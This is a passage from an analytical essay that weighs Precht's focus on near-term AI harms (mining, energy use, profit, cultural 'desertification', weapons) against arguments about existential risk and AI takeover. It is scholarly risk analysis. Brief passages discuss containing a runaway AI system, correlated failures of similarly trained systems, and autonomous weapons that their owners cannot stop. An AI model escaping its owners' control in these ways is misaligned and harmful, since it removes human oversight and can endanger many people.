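Christiano's forecast is far more pessimistic than Precht's, and a three-year deadline from one expert deserves the same suspicion as the deadlines that Precht mocks in the history of AI. Still, when people who build these systems disagree this widely, "deeply unlikely" needs an argument. Precht's best argument might be Hanson's doubt about a single runaway project. If the systems of several companies stay roughly level, none of them can easily seize everything, and people could use the others to contain one that got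 out of control. This safeguard would fail if many systems went wrong in the same way at once, which is possible because companies train them by similar methods.

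## Which harms does Precht put first, and does the ranking hold?

Precht could be right to focus on nearer harms without answering Bostrom's argument, provided those harms are serious enough. His list of them began in 2020 with mining, scrap and electricity use, and by November 2026 it included children who no longer wonder about anything.

### Mines, waste and electricity

In the first chapter of the 2020 book, Precht follows digital devices from the mine to the scrapheap. The lithium in their batteries comes from countries such as Chile, Bolivia and Argentina, where mining leaves toxic dust, salty ground and water shortages. He thinks the cobalt mines of the Congo are far worse, because soldiers and secret service men drive forced labourers there and children carry out the ore. Manufacturers deliberately build batteries that fade quickly so people keep buying new models. By his figure,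 more than 150,000 tonnes of electronic scrap from Germany alone end up in Ghana, where very poor people search the Agbogbloshie dump for anything they can use.

These harms are serious, but they come mostly from phones and laptops, and people would still want phones without AI. Precht partly concedes this when he calls digital technology one of many examples of how we use up resources. He says it matters more to him that AI represents an old way of thinking about progress.

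Electricity is a better test, because AI now causes much of the growth in demand. Precht cited two forecasts. Researchers at TU Dresden expected the web to use as much electricity in 2030 as the whole world used in 2011. Physicists at McMaster University in Ontario expected digital technology to produce about half as much greenhouse gas in 2040 as all the world's transport.

The Dresden forecast now looks far too high. The world used very roughly 20,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2011. In *Energy and AI* (2025), the International Energy Agency projected that data centres would use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, about a twentieth of the forecast. That figure leaves out networks and billions of phones and laptops, which the web also needs, but even if they tripled the total, the forecast would still be more than six times too high.

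Precht was right about the direction. The agency estimates that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024 and expects their consumption to more than double by 2030. It names AI as the most important driver of that growth. Precht also argued that efficiency gains, such as Google's use of AI to cool its servers, only help if total consumption falls, and it is still rising. The McMaster forecast is harder to check, because emissions depend on what power stations burn and 2040 is a long way off.

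Even in 2030, data centres would use only around 3% of the world's electricity. AI therefore adds to the fire in Precht's cellar, but most of that fire has other causes.

### Profit and control

Precht's second worry is about who uses AI and for what. He writes that huge data centres comb through data for profit, for the military and for the intelligence services. Kirschfeld quotes two later passages in which Precht explains why. He says that almost all AI is aimed at more control and bigger profits, and that money steers researchers' curiosity towards technology that can support new business models. He thinks this is true of most technical research, at universities as well as in industry.

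Kirschfeld, a former director at the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics in Tübingen, objected that Precht had mistaken Silicon Valley's visionaries for AI research, saw a profit motive behind nearly all such research and ignored German work. He went through the 735 papers that the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems listed for 2016 to 2018 and picked out work with no obvious business model. One group was stimulating patients' brains to help them relearn movements. Another was loading a cancer drug into a red blood cell, attaching a bacterium as a motor and steering the cell with a magnetic field. Kirschfeld admitted that Daimler, BMW, Porsche and Amazon had joined the Cyber Valley network with their products in mind, but he thought Europe needed their involvement to keep the United States and China from crushing it.

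Kirschfeld's examples refute the sweeping claim about university research, but they are much weaker against the worry itself, which concerns the AI that most people actually encounter. One of them, a blood cell propelled by a bacterium, has no effect on what people see on their phones. Kirschfeld even agreed that Precht was right to warn about companies harvesting personal data without proper consent, but he blamed firms like Google, which he did not consider part of the field of AI. That was an odd claim to make in 2020, when Google's parent company owned DeepMind, the maker of AlphaGo.

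Companies now build all the strongest systems, so Precht's focus on them has proved more apt than Kirschfeld's focus on Tübingen. In November 2026 Precht told Sichrovsky that 2.6 trillion a year was going into AI, and nobody invests on that scale out of undirected curiosity.

Kirschfeld was concerned about a different near-term harm, that a bestseller with a lopsided picture of AI would feed the hostility to science he already saw in disputes over vaccines, genetic engineering and animal testing. His criticism doesn't address the mines, the electricity or the weapons.

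### Machines that judge people

One of the German projects Kirschfeld admired was on getting computers to make "fair" decisions, which is very close to something Precht would ban. According to the publisher's blurb for the 2020 book, Precht wants to prohibit all so-called "ethische Programmierung" (ethical programming) of computers and robots, on the grounds that AI cannot judge people without making society less humane.

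Precht presumably bases this concern on his view that morality grows out of emotional ties. A machine that applies a moral rule has no such ties, so the people it judges, such as loan applicants, receive a verdict from something that can't feel pity or shame.

But the ban seems too broad. A program that ranks job applicants judges people whether or not anyone has given it moral rules. If the developers remove its fairness rule, it will still rank applicants, only less fairly. If judging is the harm, the law should restrict judging, as the European Union's AI Act does when it bans certain kinds of social scoring.

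Language models make the proposal even more awkward. Their developers train them to refuse requests for help with a bomb, and it is hard to describe that training without the word "ethical". Precht wrote before such models were widely used and may have meant something narrower. Read strictly, though, his remedy for a near-term harm would forbid part of the work on preventing an AI takeover, because much of that work involves getting machines to pursue acceptable goals.

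### Cultural desertification

By July 2026 Precht saw a new danger as the greatest. According to Express, he fears that we will be incredibly rich in information and other people's insights but will no longer connect any experience with them. He calls the result "kulturelle Versteppung", literally the turning of a culture into steppe.

He explained the mechanism more fully to Sichrovsky in November. People have always dreamed of having every question answered instantly, he said, and he compared this to *Schlaraffenland*, the land of plenty in German folk tales, where people eventually do nothing but stuff themselves and go to seed. When every answer is a click away, we stop practising thought and are likely to lose the ability, just as we have lost map-reading and mental arithmetic. The neuroscientist Manfred Spitzer had warned of "digital dementia" some fifteen years earlier. Precht thinks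 this has grown into a "kulturelle Demenz" (cultural dementia), in which people forget how to read and understand, abilities that democracy depends on. The comparison is personal for Precht, whose father, a well-read and highly creative man, had dementia, appears in the new book and died on the day it came out.

Map-reading and mental arithmetic are awkward examples for Precht, because most of us lost these skills without much harm. His argument depends on the loss of reading and judgement being worse, and it plausibly is. A calculator can make up for not knowing long division, but people who can't follow an argument can't tell when a machine's argument is bad.

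In Passau he applied the idea to children. As News.at reported, he described curiosity as an inner drive that leads people deeper into a subject, and said it exists because many questions have no answer. In his account, a child who always gets an answer at once never has to go deeper. The child also gets an "Illusion des Verstehens" (illusion of understanding), because understanding information, unlike receiving it, takes conversation and comparing sources. Precht added that children no longer see why they should learn things, since they need to read only well enough to follow the AI's answers and can compose without reading music. He said skills that people developed over thousands of years become "Knopfdruckzeug" (push-button stuff).

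The illusion of understanding has some experimental support. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in maths classes with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. Some practised without AI, some with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, and some with a version that gave hints instead of answers. During practice, the ordinary chatbot raised students' marks by 48% and the hinting version by 127%. In a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI, yet they didn't think they had learned less. The hinting version largely avoided this harm. The result fits Precht's mechanism well, since the harm occurred mainly among students who could get ready answers.

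But the trial measured performance in maths, not curiosity. A child can do well in an exam and lose all interest in the subject, or do badly and stay interested, so the main prediction Precht made in Passau remains untested.

The trial does count against Precht's rejection of lessons in using AI. He told Sichrovsky that such lessons are "illusorischer Quatsch" (illusory nonsense), because a teacher can warn children about dependence in less than an hour. He would rather rebuild schools around understanding, curiosity and judgement. But if a chatbot that gives answers does harm and one that gives hints does not, then it matters a great deal how children use these systems, and somebody has to teach them how.

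### More likely and more neglected?

Most of the nearer harms do seem more likely than a takeover. Some have already happened. Precht describes, for example, pupils who leave an exam for the toilet and ask an AI on a hidden phone. But likelihood alone doesn't settle the ranking, since a less likely harm can be more serious. Cultural desertification on the scale he fears is also a forecast, and it relies on analogy and plausible reasoning about as heavily as Bostrom's intelligence explosion does.

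Neglect supports Precht's ranking only in part. His complaint that debates about AI ignored its environmental costs was broadly fair in 2020, but by 2025 the International Energy Agency was publishing projections for data centres' electricity use. The environment was also less neglected than existential risk from AI. Precht himself describes in his chapter how green parties entered governing coalitions, and when the book appeared, the world was spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on climate protection, while at most a few hundred people were working full-time on catastrophic risks from AI. He has a better case with the cobalt miners and the scrap pickers of Agbogbloshie, who rarely come up when people discuss AI of any kind.

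Education doesn't look neglected either. Sichrovsky told Precht that Austria's education minister was introducing AI lessons. Precht thinks this is the wrong response, which is a different complaint from neglect.

### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Precht makes the claim about distraction as a rhetorical question, asking whether scenarios about highly intelligent machines don't unsettle our everyday sense of who we are more easily than the knowledge that industry is destroying the basis of our lives.

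Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists in Zurich, tested a closely related claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity, a second read about immediate harms and a third about benefits. A control group read nothing. For consistency, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the style of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing. The later experiments also asked how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter.

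People who read the alarming headlines rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. But their concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall, and in the first experiment they rated AI as slightly more capable of causing those harms. The only real hint that the headlines distracted people from immediate harms came in the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That difference was just short of significance after correction for the number of tests, and the third and largest experiment did not reproduce it. In all groups, people thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

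*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, concludes that the claim about distraction is simply untrue. That goes too far. Participants read five headlines once and answered questions straight afterwards, whereas Precht is talking about what has fascinated a culture for decades. A survey also can't show how ministers spend their time or foundations their money. The immediate harms that worried participants most included bias, misinformation and job losses, while Precht mainly means harms to ecology and culture. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich press release *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks doesn't automatically come at the expense of present ones.

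Some evidence also counts against Precht's premise that futuristic scenarios grip people more easily. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns built on existential risk have failed to mobilise people for long, partly because we avoid thinking about death and can't relate extinction to our own lives. Concern rises more when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. Several of the researchers work for advocacy groups, so they have a professional interest in which message works, but their conclusion agrees with the Zurich ratings.

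When Sichrovsky suggested the most cynical version of the claim, that AI bosses talk about doom as advertising, Precht answered that it was no PR stunt. He thinks they fear a burst bubble, because if progress is too fast, what investors have paid for is out of date the day a newer AI appears. This may explain some of the bosses' warnings, but it can't explain those of university researchers with no such investments.

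### A small chance of a very large loss

Precht may be right that a takeover is deeply unlikely, but the philosopher Huw Price (2024) argues in *Big bang, low bar* that low probability isn't enough to set such a risk aside. The worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. In his view, people who dismiss existential risk therefore carry a heavier burden of proof than people who warn of it, much as a prosecutor carries a heavier burden than the defence.

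Price's example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold weather could make the seals in the booster rockets fail, but managers overruled them. NASA's management said it aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of one in 100,000, but when the physicist Richard Feynman asked its engineers, they put the risk at about one in 100. For a technology that might endanger eight billion people, Price suggests commercial aviation's rate of roughly one serious accident in ten million flights as a very crude upper limit on risk.

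Price accepts the general objection that tiny probabilities of enormous disasters could then rule out almost anything, but replies that the probabilities people claim for AI are far from tiny. Hoes and Gilardi mention a survey of machine learning researchers in which the median respondent gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as human extinction. Precht has good reason to distrust forecasts from that profession, but even a hundredth of this estimate is one in 2,000, and no airline would accept that chance of a crash.

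He would probably answer that the same principle applies to the fire in the cellar. He believes that human beings may disappear if the industrial economy continues as it is for a few more decades. That loss would be as large as any from an AI takeover, and he thinks it far more probable, so anyone who follows Price's rule should deal with it first. This is a good reply, and it would justify putting ecology ahead of AI. It doesn't justify calling the fear of AI a debate about ghosts, because Price's rule is for deciding which risks to take seriously, and more than one can qualify.

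Price accepts that time and money are finite. He thinks this is a reason to work on near and distant risks together, because the same regulators have to deal with both, and decisions made now can limit people's options later.

### AI weapons

Weapons are the hardest case for Precht's division between near harms and far-off catastrophe. In 2020 he mentioned fully automated weapon systems in half a sentence, between intelligence services and shopping recommendations. On the July 2026 podcast he said he was watching with "äußerstem Entsetzen" (utter horror) as everyone talked about building more and more AI weapons. According to Express, he wants the world to outlaw them as it has outlawed nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

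Nuclear weapons are a poor precedent for a ban on AI weapons. Almost every state has joined the treaties against biological and chemical weapons, but no nuclear power has joined the treaty that bans nuclear ones. AI weapons would also be harder to inspect than any of these, because a drone that chooses its own targets can look exactly like one that a soldier steers and differ only in its software.

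By Precht's standards these weapons are a near harm, since governments are already buying them, but his fear about them is close to that of Bostrom's readers. He expects a "Störfall", the German word for an accident in a nuclear plant, before people understand the danger of what they are doing. Such an accident would only take a system that does something its owners didn't intend and can't stop in time, and the system needn't be evil or superintelligent. The accident might destroy one convoy, or it might start a nuclear war if the system helps to detect missile launches or advise on a response. Precht expects people to learn from the accident, which assumes that the first one will be small.
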